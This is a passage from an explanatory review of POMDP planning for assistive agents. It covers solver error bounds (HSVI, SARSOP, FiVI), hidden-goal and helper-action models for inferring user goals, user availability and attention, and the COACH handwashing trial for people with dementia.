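The speedups for the same error bound are less impressive than they look because the bounds were loose. On Hallway2, Varakantham and colleagues could not confirm that PBVI would ever reach an error bound of 1.8. Yet Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* that no policy for Hallway2 can earn more than about 0.9 from the usual starting belief. The two papers' settings differ, but a policy that earned nothing would probably have met the 1.8 bound, so EVA may have been fast partly because the bound was so easy to meet.

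Varakantham acknowledges in a footnote that there are no results for HSVI2, a solver already known to perform better than PBVI. *Point-based POMDP Algorithms* (2005), which introduced HSVI2, reports that the solver avoids linear programs and achieves more than 100-fold speedups. The comparison with PBVI therefore doesn't show that EVA was the fastest approximate method available.

### Searching from the starting belief

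HSVI2 is a version of heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which maintains a lower and an upper bound on the best possible return. The lower bound is what the plans found so far are sure to earn, and the upper bound is a value that no policy can exceed. The gap between them at the starting belief is the most that the current policy can lose compared with the best one. In the Friday report example, the best return at $p = 0.4$ is 7.1. A solver with bounds of 7.0 and 7.3 could show that the loss is at most 0.3 without knowing that exact value. A large penalty for a forbidden action doesn't enter this calculation directly.

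SARSOP, the solver that Eddy and colleagues used for project dates, works in much the same way. Both solvers search forwards from the starting belief. They take the action with the highest upper bound, then follow the observation that leads to the belief with the largest gap. Walraven (2019), in *Planning under Uncertainty in Constrained and Partially Observable Environments*, explains why they use the upper bound to choose the action. Exploring a poor action lowers its upper bound until another action looks better. Lower bounds only go up, so a search that used them to choose actions might keep choosing a poor one.

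HSVI and SARSOP save more work than belief bounds can because they concentrate on beliefs that a good policy would produce. Belief bounds exclude only beliefs that no sequence of actions could produce. If reallocating the report on Monday is clearly a mistake, HSVI and SARSOP spend little time computing what to do afterwards. The two approaches developed in parallel, and the papers on belief bounds and HSVI2 both appeared in July 2005.

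Other solvers plan online, replanning from the current belief after every real action. In *Theoretical Analysis of Heuristic Search Methods for Online POMDPs*, Ross directs the search towards the reachable beliefs where it can reduce the error most, and proves that it can get within any chosen distance of the best policy. Solvers based on Monte Carlo tree search, such as POMCP, sample possible futures instead of listing them all. For the Friday report, such a solver would simulate many users, some on track and some stalled, and try different sequences of waiting, asking and reallocating on them. It would then choose whichever first action gave the best results.

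According to Krale and colleagues, sampling solvers can handle increasingly large problems but usually can't provide an upper bound on what the best policy could earn. For example, simulations may show that a policy earns about 6.5 on average, but not whether another policy could earn 9.

Exact solvers have also become faster. The method in *Accelerated Vector Pruning for Optimal POMDP Solvers* adds constraints to each linear program only as needed, and uses only a small fraction of them. The method in *Improved Vector Pruning in Exact Algorithms for Solving POMDPs* (Hansen and Bowman, 2020) similarly limits the number of variables, which helps most when there are many states. Both methods make pruning faster, but neither reduces the number of useful vectors.

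### Deadlines

HSVI and SARSOP were designed for open-ended problems in which later rewards count for less. A task with a deadline needs a different policy at each step and often has no discounting. Walraven adapted the approach to such problems with a solver called FiVI, which keeps a separate set of vectors and upper bounds for each step. These are the times that one of its faster versions took to bring the gap at the starting belief below 0.01:

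| Problem | 5 decisions | 10 decisions | 15 decisions | 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AircraftID (12 states, 5 observations) | 0.01 s | 0.4 s | 5 s | 30 s |
| 4x5x2 (39 states, 4 observations) | 0.2 s | 3 s | 18 s | 68 s |
| Hallway (60 states, 21 observations) | 6 s | over 900 s | over 900 s | over 900 s |

The small task model in Varakantham's thesis has 25 states, five observations and five decisions, so it is about the size of the first two problems. Today's solvers could probably find a near-optimal policy for it in under a second, despite its $3^{781}$ possible plans.

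Longer horizons are still difficult. When FiVI ran out of time on Hallway, its gap was 0.08 with 10 decisions and 0.40 with 20. The policy's guaranteed return with 20 decisions was only 0.92. Walraven tried solving these problems as if they were open-ended, with a discount factor of 0.99. With 20 decisions, this earned about 6% less than FiVI's guaranteed return on 4x5x2 but about 6% more on Hallway, so a method meant for open-ended problems can do better than FiVI when FiVI doesn't have time to finish.

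### Visible facts

Solvers can also save work by separating what the assistant can see from what it can't. In the small task model, the assistant can see the clock, so each vector needs only five entries instead of 25.

The savings are much larger in Eddy and colleagues' project model, which SARSOP could handle despite its 135,252 states. That number equals 52 × 51 × 51, which matches 52 weeks, 51 possible announced dates and 51 possible true dates. The manager knows the week and the announced date, so the belief needs only 51 probabilities, one for each possible true date.

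The total number of states is therefore a poor guide to how hard a problem is. One of the maintenance problems that Krale and colleagues tested has only 64 states, but SARSOP could not solve it within an hour. In this problem, an operator looks after three components and can learn their condition only by taking measurements, which reduce the reward. This is like an assistant that can get information only by asking the user. With SARSOP's usual starting bounds, the gap between the upper and lower bounds after an hour was still 18% of the policy's guaranteed return.

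### Tighter guarantees

In problems like this one, SARSOP often has trouble lowering the upper bound. It usually starts from a bound that assumes the agent will see each state one step late. The agent won't really have that information, so the bound is too high. Krale and colleagues propose a tighter bound that assumes a two-step delay.

They illustrate the difference with a guessing game. The agent starts with even odds between two states and earns 1 for naming the right one. It can wait before guessing, but then the state switches with probability 0.2 and the agent learns nothing. The best possible return is 0.5, from guessing immediately. With a discount factor of 0.95, these are the upper bounds:

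- 0.95 if the agent sees the state after waiting, as the QMDP method assumes
- 0.76 if it sees the state one step late
- 0.61 if it sees the state two steps late

All three bounds make waiting look better than it is, but the error shrinks as the assumed delay grows.

After an hour on the three-component maintenance problem, SARSOP's gap was 10% when it started with the two-step bound, compared with 18% with the old bound. On a version with two components, the two-step bound reduced the time to a near-optimal solution from 612 seconds to 101. But it takes longer to calculate, and on some of the largest problems SARSOP did better with the old bound when it had only 10 minutes. On Hallway2, even after an hour with the two-step bound, the upper bound was still more than twice the policy's guaranteed return.

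For online planning, Barenboim and Indelman, in *Online POMDP planning with anytime deterministic optimality guarantees*, provide bounds that hold with certainty, where earlier methods offered guarantees that held only with some probability or after unlimited computing time. Their method can be added to existing tree-search solvers at little cost, provided the solver knows the model's probabilities. It works by assuming the best and the worst about every future that the search left out. If the search has left out only some observations, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most

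$$R_{\max}\sum_{\tau=t+1}^{T}(1-P_\tau)$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest possible reward or penalty, $t$ is the current step, and $P_\tau$ is the probability of the futures up to step $\tau$ that the search has included. Suppose there are four steps left after the current one and the search covers 95% of the probability at each. If no reward or penalty is larger than 10, the error is at most 10 × 4 × 0.05 = 2. A penalty of 1,000 for a forbidden action raises the bound to 200, and an infinite penalty makes it infinite. The same dependence on $R_{\max}$ made PBVI's bound useless for task management in 2007. A designer could avoid this problem by removing forbidden actions from the assistant's choices instead of penalising them.

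### What current solvers can guarantee an assistant

Varakantham wanted task-management solvers to quickly meet a preset error limit for every possible starting belief. Speed is no longer much of an obstacle for a single task with a few decisions. Designers can also set a target gap for a solver such as SARSOP or FiVI, although they can't be sure how long it will take to reach it.

The gap applies only to the starting belief the solver used, so these solvers don't provide the guarantee Varakantham asked for, which would cover every starting belief. This is less of a problem than it was in 2007, because an assistant has a particular belief when someone assigns it a task, and if planning takes a second, it can plan again whenever it reaches an unexpected belief.

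Problems are still much harder to solve when the assistant has more decisions to make. Checking on a report every hour instead of once a day raises the number of decisions in a working week from five to about 40. Planning for a team is even harder, because a single model of all nine tasks in the hiring demonstration would have millions of states.

All of these guarantees compare a policy with the best one for the same model, and a wrong number in the model can lose more value than an approximate solver does. In the Friday report example, a perfect solver given a model with an 80% answer rate will choose to ask the user at $p = 0.5$. If the user answers only 20% of the time, asking is worth 5 and reallocating is worth 6, so the assistant loses 1.0 by asking. This is twice the most that EVA could lose over five decisions with a tolerance of 0.01.

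## How does an assistant decide when the user's goal is hidden?

In the task management problem, the assistant knows the user's goal but not their progress. Often, though, the goal is what's hidden. When someone looks for a file, a program can track every folder they open without knowing which one they want. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, treat the user's goal as the hidden state. They called the first version of the model, from 2006, an assistant POMDP and later called it a hidden-goal MDP.

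### Learning a goal from one click

A state in this model is a pair $(s,g)$. Both the user and the assistant can see the situation $s$, but only the user knows the goal $g$, which the user chooses at the start and keeps until the task ends. The two take turns. On its turn, the assistant can help or do nothing. Its only evidence about the goal is what it sees the user do on the user's turns. The reward function measures the user's effort, so the assistant has no aims of its own.

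To interpret an action, the assistant needs a user policy $\pi(a \mid s,g)$, the probability that a user with goal $g$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After seeing $a$, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$P_{\text{new}}(g) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s,g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} \pi(a \mid s,g')\,P(g')}$$

The update needs no forecast of how the hidden state has changed, because the goal stays the same.

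Suppose a user wants one of three folders, Budget, Travel or Hiring. Budget and Travel are both inside Finance, and Hiring is somewhere else. The user opens Finance. With invented probabilities, the update looks like this:

| Goal | Belief before | Probability of opening Finance | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.450 | 0.70 |
| Travel | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.28 |
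| Hiring | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.02 |

One click on Finance has almost ruled out Hiring as the user's goal. It doesn't distinguish Budget from Travel, since a user with either goal would have made the same click.

### Where the user policy comes from

A new assistant has never seen its user work, so Fern and colleagues start from the assumption that people act almost rationally. They solve the task for each goal as if there were no assistant, which gives the expected return $Q(a,s,g)$ of each user action. The first estimate of the user policy is then

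$$\hat\pi(a \mid s,g) = \frac{e^{K\,Q(a,s,g)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{K\,Q(a',s,g)}}$$

The constant $K$ sets how rational the user is. If one route to the goal takes three steps and another takes five, and each step costs 1, a user with $K=1$ takes the shorter route with probability 0.88. With $K=2$ the probability is 0.98.

The assistant treats this estimate as a Dirichlet prior, which works like a set of imaginary past observations, and adds real ones as they arrive. If the prior counts as ten observations, the longer route starts with 1.2 of them. If the user then takes the longer route five times in a row, its estimated probability rises from 0.12 to 6.2/15, or 0.41. The assistant can therefore be useful on the first day and still adapt to a user with odd habits, though a user who is far from rational will mislead it at first.

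### Choosing what to do

Fern and colleagues choose actions with the QMDP method, which scores each action by its average value over the possible goals:

$$H(s,a) = \sum_g P(g)\,Q_g(s,a)$$

Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of the assistant's action $a$ if the goal were known to be $g$. QMDP assigns no value to gathering information, but Fern and colleagues argue that this does little harm when the user's own actions soon reveal the goal. A version called rollout needs less computation. It simulates a single action by the assistant and then simulates the user finishing alone.

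They did not compare these methods with the belief-bound solvers of Varakantham and colleagues because they judged existing solvers too slow to rerun after every task or too complex to implement for a comparison. Rerunning would be necessary because the assistant revises its user policy after each task, which changes the POMDP.

### Hidden goals can still be hard

In the worst case, the assistant's problem is not much easier than a general POMDP, even though only one fixed fact, the user's goal, is hidden. Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, prove that deciding whether any policy can earn a given reward over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable effect. The same question is only NP-complete for ordinary POMDPs with predictable effects. The assistant's problem is harder because the user's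 choices can still be random.

The proof uses a logical formula with several clauses. The user secretly picks one clause as the goal. The user and the assistant then take turns setting the formula's variables to true or false, and the user sets theirs at random. The assistant earns a reward if the secret clause ends up true. It can't learn which clause that is from the user's random choices, so it can be sure of the reward only if it can make every clause true whatever the user does. Deciding whether that is possible is a known PSPACE-complete problem.

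Real users rarely behave like this. Someone who wants the Budget folder opens Finance, and doesn't toss a coin.

### Offers that the user can ignore

Fern and Tadepalli therefore define a narrower model, the helper-action MDP. For every action the user can take, the assistant has a matching offer, such as opening a door before the user reaches it. They make three assumptions:

- The user is competent without help.
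- The user always accepts an offer that suits the goal.
- An offer that doesn't suit the goal costs the user nothing.

Each accepted offer earns a reward of 1. Autocomplete is a familiar example, because a user can type straight past a wrong suggestion.

Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete if the environment changes at random, but a short-sighted policy has a good guarantee. The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the user has done. For each possible offer, it adds up the prior probabilities of the listed goals that the offer would suit. It then makes the offer with the highest total, without planning further ahead.

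An assistant that knew the goal would have every offer accepted. The regret of a policy, meaning how much less it earns than this all-knowing assistant, is therefore the number of offers that the user rejects. For the short-sighted policy, the expected regret is at most the entropy of the prior $P_0$ over goals:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{rejected offers}] \le -\sum_g P_0(g)\log_2 P_0(g)$$

Each time the user rejects an offer and does something else, the assistant can rule out goals that hold at least half of the remaining probability. If the offer suited goals with at least half of that probability, the rejection rules them all out. If it suited goals with less than half, then so does the action the user chose, because the assistant would otherwise have offered that action. Only goals that suit the user's action remain possible, so again at most half of the probability is left.

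After $n$ rejections, the goals still on the list have a total prior probability of at most $2^{-n}$. The true goal is always on the list, so $n$ can't be larger than $-\log_2 P_0(g)$. Suppose four goals have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The user rejects at most one offer if the first goal is the true one, two if it is the second, and three if it is either of the others. The average of these limits, weighted by the goals' probabilities, is 1.75, which is the entropy of the prior in bits.

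An assistant that doesn't know which goals are common can treat them all as equally likely. With $|G|$ goals, it then makes at most $\log_2|G|$ rejected offers in any task, or nine for 1,000 goals. If it uses a wrong prior instead, the bound on the expected number of rejected offers grows by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the wrong prior is from the true one. No policy can do much better in general, because in some problems every policy averages at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2|G|$ rejected offers.

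Fern and Tadepalli point out that a user who told the assistant the goal would have to convey the same amount of information. The expected number of rejected offers is therefore no more than the average number of yes-or-no answers the assistant would need to identify the goal.

The guarantee is useful only when tasks are long compared with the entropy of the goal distribution. With 226 equally likely folders, it limits rejected offers to seven, which is too loose to be useful when the user can reach any folder in three clicks.

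If only one action is acceptable for each goal in each situation, the short-sighted policy is exactly optimal. The user will take that action whatever the assistant offers, so the offer doesn't affect what the assistant learns next, and planning ahead doesn't help.

### When a wrong offer has a price

The third assumption fails if a wrong action is costly or a wrong offer annoys the user. Suppose a suitable offer saves the user 1 and an unsuitable one costs them $c$. Looking one step ahead, the assistant should make its best offer only if the probability $p$ that it is suitable satisfies

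$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

When $c$ is zero, the assistant should always make its best guess. When $c$ is 1, it should guess only if it is more than 50% sure, and when $c$ is 4, only if it is more than 80% sure.

The halving argument still limits the number of wrong offers, provided the user responds to them as before, but it doesn't limit the harm they do. With eight equally likely goals, the short-sighted policy can make three wrong offers. In a task of ten steps with $c=4$, those would do 12 units of harm while the other seven offers would save only 7, so the user would have been better off without the assistant. If every offer interrupts the user, even a suitable one does some harm, and the policy makes an offer at every step.

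Because of the second assumption, if a user overlooks a suitable offer, the assistant treats the offer as unsuitable and removes the user's true goal from its list.

### Tests with people

Fern and colleagues tested their assistants on 12 computer science graduate students, who played two simple computer games. In the doorman game, players crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch wood, food or gold, and had to open a door to leave each square. The assistant could open one door in advance. In the kitchen game, players cooked one of eight dishes from ingredients on two shelves, and the assistant could do anything except pour ingredients or put them back.

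| Game and method | Fewest actions possible without help | Actions players took with help | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorman, rollout | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Doorman, planning for each goal | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Kitchen, rollout | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |
| Kitchen, planning for each goal | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |

In the doorman game, opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. It could not save everything, because the player always opened the first door.

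No one played without an assistant. The first column of numbers is what a perfect player would have needed, so the assistant may save ordinary players more than the table shows. The researchers also assigned the goals because, as Fern, Natarajan and colleagues explain in the 2006 version of *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, people in earlier informal studies had changed their minds midway. The model assumes a fixed goal, so the assistant would have handled such changes badly, and the experiment did not test them.

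The kitchen game breaks the third assumption, because a player had to put back any wrong ingredient the assistant fetched. In the 2006 tests with seven recipes, the assistant saved only about 40% of the actions. Most recipes shared the same ingredients, and the assistant often did nothing rather than fetch its best guess. In the later tests, the planning method waited until one recipe was much more likely than the rest. Rollout acted more readily and saved more actions, so the planning method was probably too cautious.

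Fern and colleagues also tried looking two or three steps ahead, using simulated players. In the doorman game, this raised the saving from 54% to as much as 62% but increased the time per decision from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen game, it made almost no difference.

### Finding folders

The third test used records of real desktop work, 810 requests to open or save a file among 226 folders. An existing program, the folder predictor, recommended three folders at the start of each request and took the user straight to the first. Fern and colleagues' version made new recommendations after every click, and could also recommend folders that the user had never opened. These are the average numbers of clicks needed to reach the right folder:

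| | One prediction | New predictions after each click |
|---|---|---|
| Previously used folders and their parents | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| All folders | 1.32 | 1.23 |

The full method saved 0.14 clicks per request compared with the existing program, or about 110 clicks over the whole dataset. The existing program was already a much larger improvement on the Windows default, which needed 2.6 clicks.

The requests were real, but the clicks came from a simulated user who took the shortest route and accepted every recommendation that shortened it. This user satisfies all three assumptions of the helper-action model by design. An earlier evaluation, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance – Evaluation, Open Problems and Extensions* (2006), found that the new method eliminated searches of more than six clicks. However, it was less likely than the old program to open the right folder immediately, because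 it had to spread its guesses over all 226 folders.

### More goals than anyone can list

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) name the hidden-goal MDP as one origin of what are now called assistance games. Their assistant helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than $10^{400}$. A correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so the assistant can do harm by trying to help.

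A standard reinforcement learning method failed under this penalty. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing, and the simulated user needed about 200 actions with or without its help. Laidlaw and colleagues' method separates predicting what the user will do from planning how to help. It cut the user's actions to 158, and the assistant built 27% of the house. People who worked with this assistant also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone.

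### When the user is mistaken

All these assistants assume that the user knows the relevant facts. The 2006 evaluation describes a cook who doesn't know which cupboard holds an ingredient and opens several to find it. An assistant that expects the cook to take the shortest route to some dish will try to infer a goal from every cupboard the cook opens. The proposed remedy was to add the user's beliefs to the hidden state.

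*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) builds a model of this kind in which the user forgets things. A simulated user in a T-shaped maze has to look at an object in one room, remember it, and walk to the arm that holds the same object. The assistant knows which arm is right, but not what the user still remembers or how quickly they forget.

At each step, each sighting of the object in the user's memory disappears with probability $\theta$. The user then makes the best choice they can based on the sightings that remain. With $\theta = 0.4$, there is an 8% chance that a single sighting lasts five steps and a 22% chance that at least one of three does, so users with this rate look at the object for longer before they leave. At $\theta = 0.7$, users set off, forget and go back to check. At $\theta = 1$, they guess without looking.

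#### Nested particle filtering

The assistant has to estimate a fixed quantity, the forgetting rate, together with a memory that changes at every step. It does this with nested particle filtering. It keeps a set of candidate rates and, for each one, a set of simulated memories. Each time the user moves, the filter

1. lets every simulated memory decay at its candidate rate,
2. works out what a user with that memory would believe, and how likely they would be to make the observed move,
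3. gives more weight to the memories and rates that made the move likely.

Suppose the assistant thinks rates of 0.1 and 0.7 are equally likely, and the user turns back to check the object. If this move's average probability across the simulated memories is 5% at the lower rate and 40% at the higher one, the probability of the higher rate rises from 0.5 to 0.89. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, the error in the estimated rate fell by 90% within 45 steps.

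#### When to give a reminder

The assistant could do nothing, remind the user of something they had seen, or tell them where to go. Reminders carried a small penalty and direct instructions a larger one. The assistant learned to leave users alone when their forgetting rate was 0.3 or less. Between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave many more hints of both kinds. At 0.9 and above, it relied more on direct instructions, because these users would forget a reminder almost at once. It usually gave its hints just before the user had to choose an arm.

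In the hidden-goal model, the assistant holds back because it isn't sure what the user wants. In this model, the assistant knows the right answer from the start but holds back because a user who remembers the object doesn't need help. The best time to advise depends on whether the user is about to act on a false or missing memory.

Zhu and colleagues tested the assistant only on simulated users. They used the same model to generate these users and to interpret their moves, so the low error shows only that the filter works when the model is right. The simulated users also believed every reminder and followed instructions whenever they were unsure. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their account of memory is probably too simple for realistic users.

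*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle to household robots. In one simulated scene, a man is wrong about where an apple is. The robot should stay silent until he looks for the apple and can't find it, then fetch it from the refrigerator. This timing is hard to get right. The best system achieved a precise intervention rate of 36.6%, and models that mapped images directly to actions stayed below 12.1%.

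### Watching instead of asking

Fern and colleagues' assistants could not ask questions. They believed a little lookahead would be enough to handle questions, but they expected watching the user to reveal most goals anyway. Watching doesn't burden the user, and since the goal doesn't change, each action the user takes adds to what the assistant already knows. As with the free signal in the Friday report example, this lowers the value of the information in an answer.

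In the folder test, users needed 1.23 clicks on average with the full method, so even a perfect answer to a question from the assistant could not save more than that. A question isn't worth asking if it takes the user more effort than one or two clicks.

Progress on a report is harder to watch, and what the assistant learned on Monday may be out of date by Wednesday.

The assistant also can't always tell the user's goal by watching, for example while a cook is still on steps that two recipes share. This usually does no harm, because the same help suits both recipes. Asking becomes more useful when help takes time to arrange. If the assistant has to order an ingredient that only one of the recipes needs, it may have to do so before the cook reaches the step that shows which dish they are making.

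## How do the models treat a user who is busy, inattentive or distrustful?

A user's goal usually stays the same during a task, but their availability, attention and trust can change. The assistant's questions can also affect attention and trust. A designer can add all three to the hidden state. The assistant can then treat the user's silence as evidence about them, and the transition function can include the effects of each question.

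### What an unanswered question reveals

In an invented example, a user is either free or busy, and the assistant can't see which. A free user answers a question within minutes with probability 0.8, and a busy user does so with probability 0.1. Each hour, a free user becomes busy with probability 0.2 and a busy user becomes free with probability 0.3. In the long run the user is busy 40% of the time, so the assistant starts with a 40% probability that the user is busy.

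The assistant asks a question and gets no reply. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user is busy rises to

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = 0.75$$

The first question had a 52% chance of an answer. If the assistant repeats it at once, the chance drops to about 28%. With a fixed answer rate, as in the Friday report example, the chance would have stayed the same.

If the assistant waits, the user may become free. Suppose an answer is worth 6 now and loses 0.6 of its value every hour. A question costs a free user 1 and a busy user 3, even if they ignore it. If the assistant can ask only once more, these are its prospects:

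| Hours waited | Belief in busy | Chance of an answer | Net value of asking then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.28 | −0.85 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.50 | −0.03 |

The assistant should wait two hours before asking again. The best delay depends on how quickly the user's state changes. If a busy user stayed busy all day, waiting would hardly improve the chance of an answer. If the user's state in each hour were independent of the hour before, waiting one hour would be enough.

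A question can also make later questions less useful. Suppose a busy user who gets a question mutes the assistant with probability 0.2. The assistant then has a 15% chance of being muted if it repeats the question at once, and a 10% chance if it waits two hours. To include this risk, the designer adds a third state, "muted", in which the user never answers.

Silence about a late report could mean that the user is unavailable or that the work is going badly. To account for both explanations, the model needs a hidden state for every combination of progress and availability.

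### People who may not answer, or may be wrong

Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, model several people who differ in how often they answer. A robot moving around an office building is unsure where it is, and it can ask whoever works in the office it has reached. Each person has an availability $\alpha_s$, an accuracy $\eta_s$ and a cost of being asked. The probabilities of silence and of a correct answer in location $s$ are

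$$\Pr(\text{silence} \mid s, \text{ask}) = 1-\alpha_s, \qquad \Pr(\text{correct} \mid s, \text{ask}) = \alpha_s\,\eta_s$$

This extends the oracular POMDP of Armstrong-Crews and Veloso, in which every question gets a correct answer. *HARPS* (2021), a planner for robots that search for a moving target with human help, similarly allows three responses to a question: yes, no and no answer.

Because availability differs between offices, the robot can infer something about where it is when nobody answers. In Rosenthal and colleagues' test problem, the robot chooses which of two offices to head for and reaches the intended one with probability 0.75. It then makes a choice that depends on which office it is in, gaining 10 if it is right and losing 10 if it is wrong. Asking a question reduces its reward by 1 if the person answers and by nothing otherwise. In one version, the person in the first office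 answers 70% of the time, the person in the second answers 40% of the time, and their answers are always correct.

When the problem is worked through with a single question, the robot does better by heading for the second office, even though the person in the first office answers more often. It earns 8.0 on average if it heads for the second office and 6.4 if it heads for the first. If it heads for the second office and nobody answers, it can be more confident that it got there, because the person in the first office would probably have replied. Its belief that it is in the intended office rises from 0.75 to 0.86. When it heads for the first office, silence lowers the same belief to 0.60.

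The result also depends on assuming that people who don't answer were not bothered by the question. Rosenthal and colleagues make this assumption and note that the robot can therefore take more risks in choosing whom to ask. The assumption is reasonable for an empty office, but a message on someone's screen can interrupt them even if they ignore it.

They also point out that people differ from noisy sensors, because asking the same person again doesn't produce an independent reading. If nobody answers, their robot takes the best action other than asking. An assistant with hours to spare can also wait until the user may be free.

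The robot can learn each person's availability while it works. After 5,000 runs, its estimates were 67% and 41%, close to the true 70% and 40%. But it doesn't know for certain whom it asked, so it counts each unanswered question partly against everyone it might have asked. Its estimate for a person who always answers can therefore drop because of a colleague who never does.

### Attention and the handwashing assistant

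People with dementia can lose track of the steps in an everyday task, and a caregiver often has to prompt them. The COACH assistant watches a person's hands through a camera above the sink and guides the person through handwashing. Boger, Poupart and colleagues (2005) described an MDP and a POMDP for this task in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia*, and tested the POMDP only in simulation.

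A prompt can fail because the user doesn't notice it or because they notice it and don't respond. Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, in *POMDP Models for Assistive Technology*, therefore use separate hidden variables for attentiveness and responsiveness. The version that real users later tried has three hidden variables for the user's condition, which Hoey, Poupart and colleagues (2009), in *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video*, call the user's attitude:

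| Variable | What it describes | When it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia level | How independently the user can wash their hands | Not during the eight-week trial |
| Responsiveness | What kind of prompt the user responds to, if any | Between one handwashing and the next |
| Awareness | Whether the user knows what they are doing | At any moment |

COACH can give a prompt, call a caregiver or do nothing. The three levels of prompt are a short spoken instruction, a more detailed one and a video demonstration. More detailed prompts carry a larger penalty because they may make the user feel less independent. The penalty is also larger if the user is aware, or if COACH has only just given another prompt. Calling a caregiver carries a large penalty if the user is aware or responsive, since they could probably have continued without the caregiver's help.

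If the user's behavior doesn't change for a long time, COACH registers a timeout, which lowers its belief that they are aware. In one session, a participant rinsed her hands without using soap and began to dry them. After 31 seconds COACH gave the mildest soap prompt, and she ignored it. The belief shifted towards her needing a more detailed prompt, so COACH played the video, which she also ignored. By then the most likely explanation was that she would not respond to any prompt, and after about 70 seconds COACH called the caregiver, who pointed to the soap.

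Prompts also change what the user's later actions mean. If someone moves their hands away from the tap unprompted, they have probably turned the water on. If they do so just after a prompt to use the soap, they may be following the prompt. The transition function includes this difference.

The full model has 207,360 states, and computing its policy took 42 hours. In simulation, the policy earned 4.8 on average, not significantly more than the 4.6 earned by a hand-written rule that prompted when the belief passed certain thresholds. The rule used the same belief as the policy, so the simulations don't show how much the belief contributed.

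### The handwashing trial

*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) reports the clinical results of a trial that used the POMDP planner. An earlier trial with four people had used an MDP.

The researchers recruited eight people at a long-term care facility in Toronto, and withdrew one because of illness and another because of aggressive behavior. Of the remaining six, five had moderate dementia and one had severe dementia. Each washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks, alternating between two weeks with a caregiver's usual help and two weeks with COACH. When COACH was running, the caregiver waited outside and came in only if COACH called her or she thought the participant needed her.

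| | Without COACH | With COACH |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate dementia: steps completed without the caregiver, out of 5 | 4.44 | 4.91 |
| Moderate dementia: interactions with the caregiver | 1.67 | 0.65 |
| Severe dementia: steps completed without the caregiver, out of 5 | 0.38 | 1.33 |
| Severe dementia: interactions with the caregiver | 15.19 | 15.56 |

For the five people with moderate dementia, interactions with the caregiver fell by 61%. (The paper gives 60% in one place and 66% in another.) Two people account for more than 90% of the drop, and two others had needed almost no help to begin with. The fifth regularly skipped the soap and ignored COACH's prompts to use it, sometimes answering "No thank you, I don't want to". She used it only when a person told her to.

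Participants performed worse when the researchers removed COACH and improved again when they brought it back, so practice alone doesn't explain the gains. But the trial had no phase in which the caregiver waited outside without COACH running, so the drop in interactions could partly reflect her absence. Mihailidis and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes resumed the task by themselves after a pause longer than most caregivers would allow. Only 30 of COACH's 147 correct prompts led directly to a completed step, so waiting may have helped as much as prompting.

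COACH also gave 152 unnecessary prompts, slightly more than the number of correct ones. The unnecessary prompts irritated and confused some participants, who were then less likely to finish the task even when the next prompts were correct.

Over a third of the unneeded prompts told people to use the soap after they had finished washing. The designers had made COACH's belief drift slowly from "finished" back to "hands not washed", so that it could recover from a mistaken belief that the task was done. Someone who dried their hands slowly would therefore get a prompt to start again.

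Hoey and Grześ (2011), in *Distributed Control of Situated Assistance in Large Domains with Many Tasks*, extend the approach to a whole kitchen. The hidden variables are the user's abilities, such as remembering that the next step in making tea is to boil the water, and each prompt is meant to restore one missing ability. Fern and colleagues' door-opening and cooking assistants took over tasks, but Hoey and Grześ argue that an assistant for this group should not, because users need to feel independent. Each part of a task has its own small POMDP, and the parts exchange estimates of how useful a prompt would be. In simulation, this method handled problems with more than $10^{15}$ states.

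### Keeping to a schedule

COACH never asks the user what they are doing. In *When Did You Start Doing That Thing That You Do?*, Chu, Song and colleagues (2011) added such questions to an assistant that helps people with cognitive impairments keep to a daily schedule. Sensors detect where the user is and what objects they touch, and the assistant can wait, prompt the user to start or stop a task, or ask what they are doing.

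To time a prompt, the assistant estimates how soon the user tends to start without one (their initiative) and how quickly they respond to one (their responsiveness). If it plans to prompt at time $t$, the expected reward is

$$P_1R_1 + (1-P_1)\big[P_2R_1 + (1-P_2)R_2 - c\big]$$

where $P_1$ is the probability that the user has already started by $t$, and $P_2$ is the probability that they respond to the prompt before the deadline. $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the values of starting and of missing the task, and $c$ is the cost of a prompt. With values of 10, −10 and 2 for these, and invented probabilities, prompting halfway through the time allowed works best:

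| Time of prompt | Already started | Responds in time | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 0 | 0.98 | 7.6 |
| Halfway | 0.6 | 0.9 | 8.4 |
| Near the end | 0.8 | 0.4 | 7.2 |

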